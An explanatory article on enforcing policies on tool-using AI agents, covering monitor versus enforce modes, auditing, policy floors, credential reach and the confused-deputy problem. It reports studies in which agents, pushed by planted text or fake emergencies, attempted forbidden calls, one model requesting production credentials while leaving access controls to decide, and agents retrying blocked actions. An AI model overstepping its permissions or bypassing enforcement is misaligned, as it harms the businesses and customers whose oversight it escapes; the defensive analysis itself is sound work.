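OpenShell can also ask an operator about an unlisted address. It blocks the connection and displays the request, and if the operator approves, it adds the address to the sandbox's policy. According to NVIDIA, the new permission survives restarts and lasts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. The operator's approval therefore applies to later connections too, unlike a supervisor's approval of a $900 refund, which covers only that payment.

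By contrast, rules about individual requests on a permitted connection only log violations by default, until the operator sets them to enforce. NVIDIA recommends starting in this audit mode and switching to enforce after checking that the rules match the intended use.

The difference is easy to overlook. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* includes a sample policy with entries for GitHub and npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Both entries set access to "read-only", but only the GitHub entry sets enforcement to "enforce". Under NVIDIA's documented default, OpenShell would log an attempt to publish a package to npm but still allow it. An operator who copied the npm entry for the payment service would have a policy that appears to allow only lookups but also lets payouts through.

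### Permissive mode in older systems

Administrators used monitor modes long before AI agents existed. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux that the US National Security Agency released in 2000, has a permissive mode in which the kernel logs forbidden operations but lets them run. An administrator can make the whole machine permissive or only one category of program, much like AgentCore's switches for the engine and for each policy. Permissive mode can reveal more problems than enforcement does, because a program that would stop at its first refusal keeps running, and the log also shows any forbidden operations that come later.

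Web browsers have a similar feature. A website can send the browser a content security policy, which lists the sources from which a page may load scripts, images and other material. If the site marks the policy as report-only, the browser reports violations but loads the material anyway. The site can enforce one policy while testing a stricter one. Each policy can only add restrictions, so one draft can't cancel another's effect the way the draft forbid cancelled the draft permit for the $900 refund.

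### Whether a stated rule is in force

An auditor who finds a policy in AgentCore that limits refunds to less than $500 can't tell from its text whether larger refunds are blocked. She has to check both the policy's mode and the engine's mode, which is part of the gateway's configuration and doesn't appear in the list of policies. The list can also be misleading, because a policy's status and its enforcement mode are separate fields. In AWS's sample output, a log-only policy has the status "ACTIVE".

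She should also ask whether the agent's program can skip the check. Kaptein and colleagues call it voluntary compliance if the program can, and enforced compliance if no action can run without passing the policy engine.

Today's settings also don't show whether the limit was in force last month. An administrator can switch an AgentCore policy to LOG_ONLY and back without changing its name, identifier or text, so comparing old and new copies wouldn't reveal the switch. Kaptein and colleagues recommend recording the active policy version with every decision. The record should also include the mode, as Lumen's log entries do. NVIDIA describes a revision history for each OpenShell sandbox and a command that retrieves the exact policy in effect, along with a hash for verifying it.

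Operators also need to establish who may change the mode, since changing it can take very little effort. In Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, a developer finds that a setup script has put the engine in ENFORCE mode and changes it to LOG_ONLY in the console. AWS describes a separate administrator role for setting up and modifying gateways and policies. The agent must not have access to this role, or it could turn off enforcement before making a refund.

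Wazuh's console asks for confirmation before an administrator switches to enforce mode, because enforcement could interrupt someone's work. An auditor should worry more about a switch from enforce mode to monitor mode. Customers don't complain when a limit stops working, so the company could reasonably require a second person to approve that switch.

The auditor also needs a record of each change. AWS's *Log Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway API calls with CloudTrail* explains that CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log, records who called the gateway service and when. AWS lists UpdateGateway, the command that can change the engine's mode, among the gateway events. UpdatePolicy changes the mode of a single policy, so she should check separately that the company's logs capture that command. CloudTrail omits data events, which cover operations performed on or in a resource, unless the company turns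 them on. The company might therefore know who switched the engine to LOG_ONLY but have no CloudTrail record of what the agent did next.

Finally, she can take a sample of refused refunds and search the payment service's records for the same payment number and amount at about the same time. A refusal in the log doesn't prove that the gateway blocked the refund, because AgentCore also records refusals in monitor mode. If the money went out and nobody approved the refund later, the limit was not in force for that call, regardless of the settings.

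## What monitoring can show before blocking begins

Once the company has a draft rule and a working enforcement point, it can run the rule in monitor mode before enforcing it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend this for every new policy, mainly because a rule that looks reasonable can stop legitimate work. The company would log the results without acting on them, and compare them with a representative sample of the agents' work before blocking anything.

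A bad rule can stop an agent from doing any work. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns written company policies into checks on tool calls, gives the example of a retail agent. The written policy told the agent to authenticate each customer by looking up their user ID. The draft rule blocked tools until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two that look up user IDs, so the agent could not have helped anyone. The system removed those two tools from the rule before enforcing it, but an hour in monitor mode would also have exposed the mistake, because the log would have shown a refusal in every conversation.

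Monitoring lets violations continue while the company collects data, and how much this matters depends largely on whether the company can undo them. For example, under the earlier assumptions, the rule about refund requests that come from attachments flags 99 bad refunds and 99 genuine ones a month. Someone has to review these 198 requests in both monitor and enforce modes. If the average refund is $200, the company loses $19,800 during a month of monitoring and saves 99 genuine customers from waiting, at a cost of $200 per customer.

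Suppose the agent issues store credit instead of refunding money. The company can read the log each evening and cancel bad credits before customers spend them. If it cancels 95 of the 99, it loses $800 on the other four, or about $8 for each genuine customer it saves from waiting. Monitoring before blocking is therefore reasonable for store credit, though it is hard to justify for refunds.

Payouts are an easier case. The support agent's job doesn't include them, so a rule against them can't block legitimate work, and the company might never recover the money from a wrong payout. It should enforce that rule from the first day. When an irreversible action has legitimate uses, as refunds do, the company can test the draft rule on saved calls and then hold flagged requests for a supervisor.

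### Whether blocking deters attempts

Enforcing early would have a further benefit if agents stopped attempting forbidden actions once something blocked them. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared three conditions:

- **Unmonitored:** No policy layer is present.
- **Observe:** The policy layer runs in monitor mode. The model receives the same prompts, tool descriptions and results as in the unmonitored condition.
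- **Enforce:** The policy layer blocks forbidden calls, returns a denial message and removes personal data from tool results.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 with simulated tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven scenarios that pushed the model towards a forbidden action, for example by inventing an emergency or claiming to be a senior official, and two that asked for something permitted. They also varied whether the request named the tool and whether the system prompt was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. They ran every combination three times in February 2026 and got 17,420 usable results out of 17,496 planned.

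A run counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden call. Fixed code scored each attempt before the policy layer acted on it, so a blocked attempt counted the same as a successful one. A run counted as a leak if the model attempted a forbidden call and planted personal data appeared in its text.

Under the neutral prompt, enforcement made no detectable difference to the share of safe runs in any of the six models. The largest change was 4.5 percentage points, and the test could easily have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points. Observe mode made no detectable difference either, and its largest change was 2.7 points. But enforcement reduced leaks in all six models, from a 6-point drop for Claude to a 31-point drop for GLM.

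Enforcement did not eliminate the leaks. GLM leaked data in 57% of its runs under the neutral prompt, averaged over the three conditions. If observe mode left the rate unchanged, a drop of 31 points implies leaks in about 67% of runs without enforcement and 36% with it. The remaining leaks may have come from permitted calls whose results contained personal data that the redaction patterns missed.

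Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches forbidden calls but doesn't detectably deter them. However, their experiment could hardly have detected deterrence. The model found out about the enforcement only when the policy layer refused a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. Until then, it had received almost the same text as in the other conditions, apart from any redacted data, so there was little reason for its first attempt to differ. An agent that tried one payout, read the refusal and gave up would get the same score as one that tried 50.

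The experiment therefore shows that enforcement can stop the harm from an attempt without preventing the attempt. It does not show whether a refusal discourages the next attempt, or whether a model that knows the rules in advance makes fewer attempts.

Some evidence suggests that advance warning helps. In the same experiment, the safety prompt raised GPT-5.2's share of safe runs from 31% to 73%, and Claude's from 80% to 95%. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, compared a simple list of permitted tools with a Google policy engine that writes a new policy for each task. In 388 runs of short, ordinary tasks, agents that could read the list in their prompt attempted only one call outside it. The list worked less well as a warning on longer tasks, where agents that believed they needed a missing tool kept trying, in some cases until they reached a limit of 200 retries.

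A model may also take less care when it expects a policy to block unsafe requests. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it and resolved not to help bypass security. It then requested four production credentials, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The policy layer blocked the requests because the run was in enforce mode. In monitor mode, the model would have received the credentials. One transcript can't show how common this is, but it is a reason not to tell an agent that a policy protects its tools when the policy only records requests.

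### After the first refusal

Monitor mode records what happens when nothing is refused, so its log can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. Suppose a draft rule would block a $400 refund. In monitor mode, the refund goes through and the conversation ends. In enforce mode, the agent might have apologised and stopped, asked a supervisor, proposed two refunds of $200 or falsely told the customer that the money was on its way.

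The log is still good evidence about the first refusal in each task. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a guard whose decision procedure they had proved correct with Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. On one benchmark, they ran each task with and without the guard, starting from the same state and always taking the model's most likely output. In 82.8% of pairs, the two transcripts matched exactly up to the first call the guard would stop.

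After that call, the two runs can diverge completely. In the medical tasks, the agent had read-only permission, so the guard blocked the call to register the patient, and most later calls failed because the patient did not exist. Monitor mode would have logged the violation but let the registration go through, so those later failures would not have appeared. Across the seven areas tested, out of 14 in the benchmark, the read-only policy reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. About half of the lost tasks were medical ones in which the guard had blocked the registration.

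Rules that require somebody's consent are particularly hard to test in monitor mode. Suppose the company drafts a rule that refunds of $300 or more need a supervisor's approval. Nobody asks the supervisor while the rule is only monitored, so the log shows every such refund as a refusal, even if she would have approved nearly all of them. The count can also be too low. When Sankar and colleagues checked saved runs from unguarded customer-service agents, they could not test for the customer's consent and found only 13 calls without proper authority. The live guard stopped 572 such calls in twice as many runs, including 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed.

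#### How agents respond

Repeated attempts also make the number of refusals in enforce mode hard to predict. In the customer-service tests, agents that received a bare refusal made 983 blocked calls while attempting 620 distinct actions. When the guard also explained which rule the call had broken and suggested a remedy, they made 719 blocked calls while attempting 526. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. The completion rate with explanations was not significantly different from the rate without the guard, so a company should probably explain every refusal.

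Recovery also depends on the task. Tiffany and colleagues found that on long tasks, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On short tasks, only 17 of 54 blocked calls were followed by an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. The blocked call in a short task was usually the change the user had asked for, such as sending a particular email, and there was no other way to make it. A refund is much more like these short tasks than the long ones.

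An agent may also hand the case to a person. In an airline test from *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first attempt to book it failed because of a formatting error. The policy required a fresh confirmation immediately before each booking, so the gate blocked the agent's retry. The agent told the customer about the block and transferred her to a human. In monitor mode, the retry would have gone ahead.

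Models differ so much that the company can't assume its results will hold if it switches to another one. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that could refuse to return results for unanswerable questions and explain why. The refusals raised the average share of these questions that the agent declined to answer from 24.4% to 83.7% with two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 1.4% to 3.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

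To learn how its own agent responds to refusals, the company has to refuse some calls. It could enforce the attachment rule for a randomly chosen 5% of customers and keep monitoring the rest. It should select customers rather than individual calls so that a refused customer can't succeed by asking again. With 198 flagged requests a month, the trial would produce about ten refusals a month. Someone could read every one of those conversations and notice if the agent lies about refunds, but ten refusals are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

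### What zero flips can establish

AWS describes a "sustained zero" of decision flips as the sign that promoting a policy won't block current traffic. This is true of the requests AgentCore has already evaluated. Whether it is true of future requests depends on how many requests AgentCore has evaluated and how similar the new ones are to them.

Suppose the draft would flip a share p of all requests, and the requests are independent. The probability of seeing no flips in n requests is

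(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is approximately

p ≈ 3/n

If monitoring finds no flips in 3,000 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or ten flips a month at 10,000 refund calls. To lower that bound to one flip a month, the company would need 30,000 consecutive requests without a flip, which would take three months.

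Refund requests are not entirely independent. If 3,000 calls come from 300 customers who each made ten similar requests, the evidence is closer to 300 independent observations, and the bound rises towards 1%. At 10,000 calls a month, 3,000 calls also cover only about nine days, which may not include a holiday sale or a faulty product. And an attacker may wait until the rule is in force before looking for a way around it.

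Zero flips can also mean that the rule doesn't work. A forbid that names the wrong action will never match, and a Cedar forbid that relies on a missing value produces an error instead of a match. AWS reports a separate metric for requests whose log-only evaluation was incomplete, and the company should leave those requests out of n. It should also make a few test calls that the draft ought to block, and disregard the zero if they produce no flips.

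#### From calls to tasks

A low rate of wrongful blocks per call can disrupt a large share of long tasks. If each call has a 0.5% chance of a wrongful block and the errors are independent, the chance that a 40-call task contains at least one is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

For a refund conversation with four calls, the figure is only 2%.

A wrongful-block rate of 0.5% is realistic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. Auto mode uses a language model to decide which of the coding agent's actions may run without a person's approval. At 0.4%, about 15% of 40-call tasks would contain at least one wrongful block.

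Errors are rarely independent, though. A rule that misclassifies one kind of request may block the same task repeatedly without affecting others. If an average of 0.5% of calls are blocked, the share of 40-call tasks affected could be anywhere from 0.5%, if every call in those tasks is blocked, to 20%, if no task has more than one block. Tiffany and colleagues found that their 54 refusals on short tasks were clustered in 20 tasks, whereas refusals spread at random would have affected about 50 of the 388 runs. The company should therefore count both the flips and the tasks that contain them.

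An agent may still complete a task after a block. Anthropic says that an agent wrongly blocked in auto mode usually needs only one retry, because it receives the reason for the block and looks for another approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

The recovery rates from Sapien show how much this matters. If 0.5% of calls are wrongly blocked and agents recover from 84% of those blocks, about 3% of 40-call tasks would contain a wrongful block that the agent doesn't recover from. If agents recover from 31%, the figure is about 13%. Monitoring can estimate the rate of wrongful blocks, but measuring the recovery rate requires a trial with real refusals.

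### Choosing a threshold from labelled calls

Some policies depend on a score, such as a model's estimate of how likely a refund request is to be fraudulent, rather than a fixed limit. The company has to choose the score at which the policy blocks a request. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more requests from genuine customers.

Anthropic measured this trade-off in auto mode. A quick first check, told to block when in doubt, wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second, more careful check of the blocked calls reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

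A log of refusals is not enough to choose a threshold, because a person still has to label which refusals were correct. *POLAR* (2026), which evaluates another guard for tool calls, lists the calls that the guard blocked most often but cannot establish how many would have done harm, and some may have been legitimate requests.

AWS recommends starting in log-only mode with a plausible threshold, such as 0.7, and collecting scores for days or weeks. If the company has labelled examples, it can then calculate precision (the share of blocked calls that are bad) and recall (the share of bad calls that are blocked) for each possible threshold. Without labelled examples, AWS suggests labelling a sample of calls with high, medium and low scores.

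Suppose the company scores 10,000 refund requests and establishes that 100 are fraudulent. It calculates that a missed fraud costs $200 and a wrongful block costs $10 in staff time:

| Block at or above | Fraudulent requests blocked | Genuine requests blocked | Precision | Recall | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 45% | $11,150 |
| 0.6 | 73 | 127 | 37% | 73% | $6,670 |
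| 0.4 | 89 | 911 | 9% | 89% | $11,310 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.6, even though nearly two thirds of the requests it blocks are genuine. If each wrongful block cost $60 because the customer took her business elsewhere, 0.8 would be cheaper. The choice depends on what the errors cost, so developers should make it with the people who know those costs.

In practice, the company won't know that there are exactly 100 fraudulent requests. By the table's figures, 9,000 requests score below 0.4, including 11 fraudulent ones. If staff label a random 300 of the 9,000, they will probably find no fraud. By the 3/n rule, the true rate in that group could still be 1%, or 90 requests, and the recall at a threshold of 0.6 could then be as low as 41%. The company also has to weight each sample by the number of requests it represents. If staff label 300 high-scoring and 300 low-scoring requests and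 pool the results without weighting, they will greatly overestimate how common fraud is.

Monitoring makes labelling easier, because the company can see what happened after each refund. A customer may return the broken chair, or her bank may report that somebody stole her card. Once the policy blocks these requests, the company loses much of that evidence, and a wrongly refused customer may look like a fraudster who gave up. After switching to enforce mode, the company can keep collecting labels by sending a random sample of blocked requests to a supervisor.

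### Rules that stay in monitor mode

Nothing forces a company to finish monitoring. If a newly enforced rule blocks genuine refunds, customers complain the same day and the manager who switched it on gets the blame. While the rule stays in monitor mode, the losses are spread over many small payments and no one in particular is responsible. Each week, a few more unusual cases turn up that seem worth investigating before enforcement begins.

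Older systems with a report-only mode create the same temptation to put off blocking. DMARC, an email standard, lets the owner of an internet domain tell receiving mail servers what to do with messages that fail a check of the sender's domain. With the setting "none", the owner can receive reports about forged messages without asking the servers to block them. A website's owner can likewise leave its content security policy in report-only mode indefinitely.

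Email and web figures can't show how long companies leave agent policies in monitor mode. A domain owner may need newsletter and billing companies to correct their own settings before it can block safely, and a website may load scripts from dozens of suppliers. The refund company controls the agent, the policy and the enforcement point, so it has fewer reasons to wait. A wrong refund also takes money directly from the company, so the cost of waiting should be easier to notice.

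It helps to set a deadline for deciding whether to enforce a rule. Before monitoring starts, the company can name who will decide, how many requests that person needs to see and what rate of wrongful blocks they will accept. If the rule exceeds that rate, they should have it rewritten or withdrawn, because a rule that will never be enforced gives a misleading picture of the company's controls.

### Whether records satisfy the EU AI Act

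Whether a good log is enough to comply with the EU AI Act, even if the policy never blocks anything, may depend on what the agent does. The Act places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, which Kaptein and colleagues describe as those that make or support consequential decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. An agent that helps decide who receives a public benefit might be high-risk, but one that issues refunds for furniture probably isn't.

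Three articles matter most here, on their reading:

- **Article 9** requires risk management throughout the system's life. Monitoring contributes to this by revealing risks, but a company that records the same violation every week and does nothing is hardly managing it.
- **Article 12** requires the system to log its operation automatically. A monitor-mode log can help meet this duty, and it is more useful than a plain record of actions because it also contains the policy's decisions.
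- **Article 14** requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use and intervene when necessary. Records alone fall short. An official who reads on Tuesday that the agent wrongly rejected a claim on Monday had no chance to stop it.

Article 14 doesn't necessarily require a policy engine that blocks every violation. A company could combine monitor mode with immediate alerts and a way to halt the agent. A person could then prevent the next action, though not the one that triggered the alert. For decisions that are hard to reverse, it seems safer to interpret the article as requiring approval before the agent acts. But sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of the article while defeating its purpose, as Kaptein and colleagues point out.

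Kaptein and Khan also argue that checks made after an event cannot satisfy any rule that demands prevention. This follows because such checks come too late to prevent the event. However, how regulators will apply the Act to agents is still unsettled, and Kaptein and Khan have a commercial interest in enforcement.

Kaptein and colleagues give August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, but the EU has since postponed them, giving companies more time. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

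The log can itself create legal problems, because it may contain the personal data the policy is supposed to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing it in two parts. Auditors would have broad access to the decisions and policy versions, while customers' messages and tool results would be available only for investigating an incident.

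## Why a policy floor may not contain an agent with broad credentials

Once a company has rules that work, it may want some of them to cover all the agents it runs, whichever team builds them. These minimum restrictions form a policy floor. A team can add restrictions for its own agent but can't remove any from the floor. The refund company's floor might forbid agents from closing the payment account or creating new keys for it.

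"Policy floor" has no standard definition, so the one used here is a working definition. TapPass, a small company that sells controls for agents, uses "org floor" in its documentation in much the same sense. When a TapPass definition forbids a capability such as running code, no project or agent setting can lift the ban. Someone has to edit the definition itself, which TapPass treats as a separate, audited step.

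The word "floor" is slightly confusing, because a minimum of restriction is a maximum of permission. If F is the set of actions the floor permits and L is the set the team permits for its own agent, then the agent's policy permits

P = F ∩ L

The team can make P smaller than F but never larger. If the floor forbids very little and the team adds nothing, the agent may do almost anything.

Floors tend to be permissive because they have to suit every agent. The support agent never makes payouts, but an agent in the finance department may make them every day, so a rule for all agents can't forbid them. In general, if the company's agents need the sets of actions N₁, N₂, …, Nₖ, then F has to contain N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ. If the company adds an agent with unusual duties, the floor has to permit the actions those duties require, and it then permits them for every other agent too.

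### How far the agent can reach

An agent's effective reach is the set of actions it can complete. It depends on the agent's credentials, the policy and the routes open to it. It helps to treat an action as an operation plus its route, so that a payout through the gateway and a payout sent straight to the payment service count as two actions, even though they move the same money.

Three sets are enough to work out the reach:

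- **C** contains the actions that the agent's credentials permit, by any route open to it.
- **P** contains the actions that the policy permits.
- **M** contains the actions that pass through an enforcement point.

In enforce mode, the effective reach is

C ∩ (P ∪ not-M)

where not-M means every action outside M. The credentials have to permit the action, and then either the policy permits it too or there is no enforcement point on the route. In monitor mode, the effective reach is simply C.

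With the payment key from the refund example, which permits 40 operations although the job needs only 6, the results are very different:

| Arrangement | Operations within reach |
|---|---|
| All calls pass through the gateway, and the policy permits only the 6 operations the job needs | 6 |
| All calls pass through the gateway, the floor forbids 5 operations, and the team permits the rest | 35 |
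| The policy permits only 6 operations, but the agent holds the key and can contact the payment service directly | 40 |
| Any policy in monitor mode | 40 |

The 35 operations include payouts and 28 others that the agent doesn't need. The agent can perform all 35 only if the team permits everything the floor leaves open. Cedar denies by default, so a floor made of forbid policies permits nothing by itself, and the team has to add permit policies for its agent. A developer in a hurry to get the agent working could do this with one policy that permits every action.

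When the agent has a direct route as well as the gateway, it can attempt each of the 40 operations by either route, which makes 80 possible actions. Under the strict list, the gateway permits 6 operations and refuses the other 34, but the agent can still perform all 40 by the direct route.

These counts are crude because they give a lookup the same weight as a payout. The formula also works if each action is defined more finely to include its amount. A $1,800 refund and a $180 refund are then different members of C, and the $500 rule removes only the larger one.

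The sets can also change while the agent is running. M shrinks if an enforcement point fails open during an outage, and C grows if the agent can create a new key or read a file that contains one. C therefore has to include every credential the agent could find, as well as those the company gave it, and a ban on creating keys is one of the more useful rules to put in a floor.

### The argument against relying on a floor

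The argument has three steps:

1. The agent's credentials permit more than its task needs.
2. Some route avoids the enforcement point, or the floor permits harmful actions, or the check can't tell on whose behalf the agent is acting.
3. The agent can therefore complete harmful actions while the floor is in force.

Each step is open to objection, and one of the objections succeeds.

#### Do the credentials have to be so broad?

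Agents often don't need broad credentials. The company could replace its secret key with a restricted one that allows refunds and lookups but not payouts. The key's permissions would then be close to what the job needs, and a loose policy floor would matter much less.

But a service may not offer a setting that matches the task. The restricted key would set no limit on amounts and would still let the agent read every customer's record, although the agent needs only the record of the customer it is talking to. Excess authority is therefore common, but how much of it remains is partly the company's choice.

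#### Can the company close every other route?

A policy floor can contain an agent with broad credentials, at least in principle. If only the gateway holds the key, every call to the payment service has to pass through the gateway, and the agent's reach reduces to C ∩ P, the operations that both the credential and the policy allow. If the policy permits 6 operations, the agent can reach at most those 6, whether the key covers 40 operations or 4,000.

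This objection is correct. Complete mediation and a strict list of permitted actions can contain an agent with broad credentials, so a policy floor may, but won't necessarily, fail to contain one. This should only partly reassure a company, because the strict list is in the team's own policy for that one agent, and the floor adds little to it. Somebody also has to keep the mediation complete. If a developer pastes the key into a test script that the agent can read, the agent can bypass the gateway, and nothing in the gateway's log will show it.

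The broader the key, the worse such a mistake is. While the gap is open, the agent can reach 40 operations with the secret key, but only 6 with a key restricted to those 6.

#### Could the floor be stricter?

A policy floor can include rules for particular agents. The refund company could bar every agent except the one in finance from issuing payouts, and the support agent would lose that access without any action by its team. This is a good way to restrict a few very dangerous operations.

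It becomes harder to maintain as the company adds agents. To do the same for 50 agents and several hundred operations, a central security team would have to know what each agent's job requires and keep up as those jobs change. The security team would then be writing every other team's policy. If it gets one wrong, an agent stops working, and there will be pressure to loosen the rule.

#### Does reach matter if the agent never uses it?

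Reach describes the worst case, but most agents nearly always do what people ask. If the support agent attempted an unwanted payout once in a million calls, a company handling 10,000 calls a month would expect the first one after about eight years.

The rate can be much higher when somebody is trying to cause the action. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test in which planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, which a company might choose for high-volume work, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o mini, which attempted it every time, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never did.

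These attempts took place in a sandbox, and no money moved. One person wrote the test material, and each trial lasted a single turn, so the percentages are a poor guide to what would happen at a real support desk. Still, they make it hard to dismiss reach as a theoretical concern, especially for a company that picks a cheap model to answer thousands of customers.

### The confused deputy

An action can draw on the wrong party's authority even in the safest arrangement in the table, where every call passes through the gateway and the policy permits only 6 operations.

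A customer gives the support agent somebody else's email address and asks where that person's sofa is going. The customer has no right to see the record, but the company's key can read every record, and looking up customers is one of the six permitted operations. So the policy allows the lookup, and the agent gives the customer the other person's home address.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name dates from 1988, when Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run:

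1. The compiler collected statistics on how people used it and saved them in a file in a system directory. To make this possible, Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in that directory.
2. The compiler also offered users optional debugging output, and each user could name the file that should receive it.
3. The same directory contained Tymshare's billing records. One user gave the name of the billing file.
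4. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file. It could, so it wrote the debugging output over the billing records, which were lost.

The compiler had the user's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using.

Hardy considers several extra checks and finds a fault in each. The compiler can't refuse to write in other directories, because users often have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write in the system directory, because some people have legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. A floor made of prohibitions has the same weakness because it covers only the dangers somebody has listed.

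Tymshare's rules for opening a file grew more complicated with every repair. When Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The company also tried letting a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, so the compiler could not overwrite that file by mistake and would not need the extra checks.

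#### Why the operation alone isn't enough

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns Hardy's story into a definition. A privilege is a pair (o, r), meaning operation o on resource r, and Priv(X) is the set of privileges that X holds. A deputy D is confused by a user U if

- (o, r) is not in Priv(U),
- (o, r) is in Priv(D),
- U sends D a request, and
- D carries out (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

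Taken literally, this definition would make every refund a confused deputy case, because no customer can operate the company's payment account herself. Gallo therefore refines it by asking whether the user was entitled to *cause* the action. A customer who paid twice is entitled to cause a refund of the second payment, but not to cause the agent to disclose a stranger's address.

Gallo then proves that some checks can't make this distinction. If two people request the same customer record and only one of them is the customer, a check that reads only the operation and the record receives the same input both times, so it has to give the same answer. It will either refuse the customer her own record or show it to the other person. To treat the two requests differently, a check has to read something about what caused the call.

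The proof is short but covers any floor made up of rules such as "lookups allowed, key creation forbidden". Gallo offers a model, not a working system, and leaves open how a program would produce trustworthy evidence of what caused each step. A manipulated agent might also claim to have started an action itself when somebody had requested it.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, reach a similar conclusion by starting from the language model. In their example, an agent receives the same instruction to delete a file in several situations. Whether the deletion is an attack or ordinary tidying depends on who gave the instruction and what the user wanted done. To distinguish the two, a check would need information about which piece of text the model was following. Siu and colleagues define an ideal function that would identify this text, but concede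 that a perfect one may be impossible to build.

A company often knows who is asking because the customer has logged in. The program can then add her identity to each request, and a rule can refuse any lookup of a record that isn't hers. That solves the problem of the sofa's address, but it doesn't stop a hidden instruction in her receipt from leading to a refund, because she is logged in then too. Surapani and colleagues describe the decision as using two graphs. One shows who passed authority to whom, which includes the login, and the other shows where each piece of content came from, which includes the receipt.

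A check can't determine whose authority is in use if its rules consider only the agent's identity and the operation, though some policies can. A floor is likely to consist mostly of rules with this limit. It also has to work for agents that have no customers, and a rule about the logged-in customer wouldn't apply to them.

### What agent frameworks do by default

Most developers build an agent on a framework, a package of ready-made code that passes tool calls from the model to the tools. Two studies from 2026 found no default check of these calls against a policy. Such a check would make unmediated routes fairly rare.

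#### Checks on the tool but not on the values

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, read the public code of LlamaIndex, Stripe's agent toolkit, and LangChain and its companion LangGraph. He wanted to know whether any of them checks, before running a tool, that the specific values in the model's call are allowed.

All three let the developer choose which tools the agent has. None checks the values against a policy by default:

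- **LangChain and LangGraph** look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. Developers can add a step for human approval.
- **LlamaIndex** checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, the model receives an error message, and the framework doesn't treat this as a security event.
- **Stripe's toolkit** has a list of permitted actions and respects the limits of a restricted key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, the customer and the payment number that the model supplied.

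If a developer gives the support agent a refund tool in any of these frameworks and adds no check, the model therefore decides the size of the refund. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may apply further checks, and it describes specific versions of the code. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that the missing check is a defect in the frameworks, whose design leaves it to the developer to add one.

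Microsoft's toolkit uses LangChain's callbacks as hooks, but Mellafe Zuvic classes these callbacks as a way to observe calls, not a guaranteed way to block them. A company that uses such a policy product should attempt a forbidden call and check that it fails.

He then built a check of his own, ScopeGate, which puts each call through these stages:

1. The policy has to list the tool.
2. Arguments such as an account number have to be on a list of approved values.
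3. An amount has to be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. A payment has to carry a label that prevents the service from making it twice.

ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a stage or causes an error. In the main test, a simulated model used LangChain to try to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain alone made the change in a mock payment system, but ScopeGate blocked the same call because the new account was not on the approved list.

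ScopeGate also refused all 48 disguised calls in a prepared set. In a further run, another language model read the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorized attempts.

An earlier version of ScopeGate had failed one of the prepared tests. Every ordinary comparison with the special value NaN ("not a number") is false. A rule that refuses amounts greater than 500 therefore lets NaN through, while a rule that permits only amounts between 0 and 500 refuses it. The refund agent's policies use the second, safer form, but a developer who writes the limit as a prohibition in ordinary code could easily make the same mistake.

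These results support the objection that mediation and a strict policy can be enough. The key used in the test allowed every action, and the unauthorized calls still failed. The results also depend on two conditions that Mellafe Zuvic states: every call with an effect must pass through ScopeGate, and no part of the policy may come from a language model, even if the rules are written in advance. AWS's approach, in which a model drafts rules and a person reviews them, would break the second condition.

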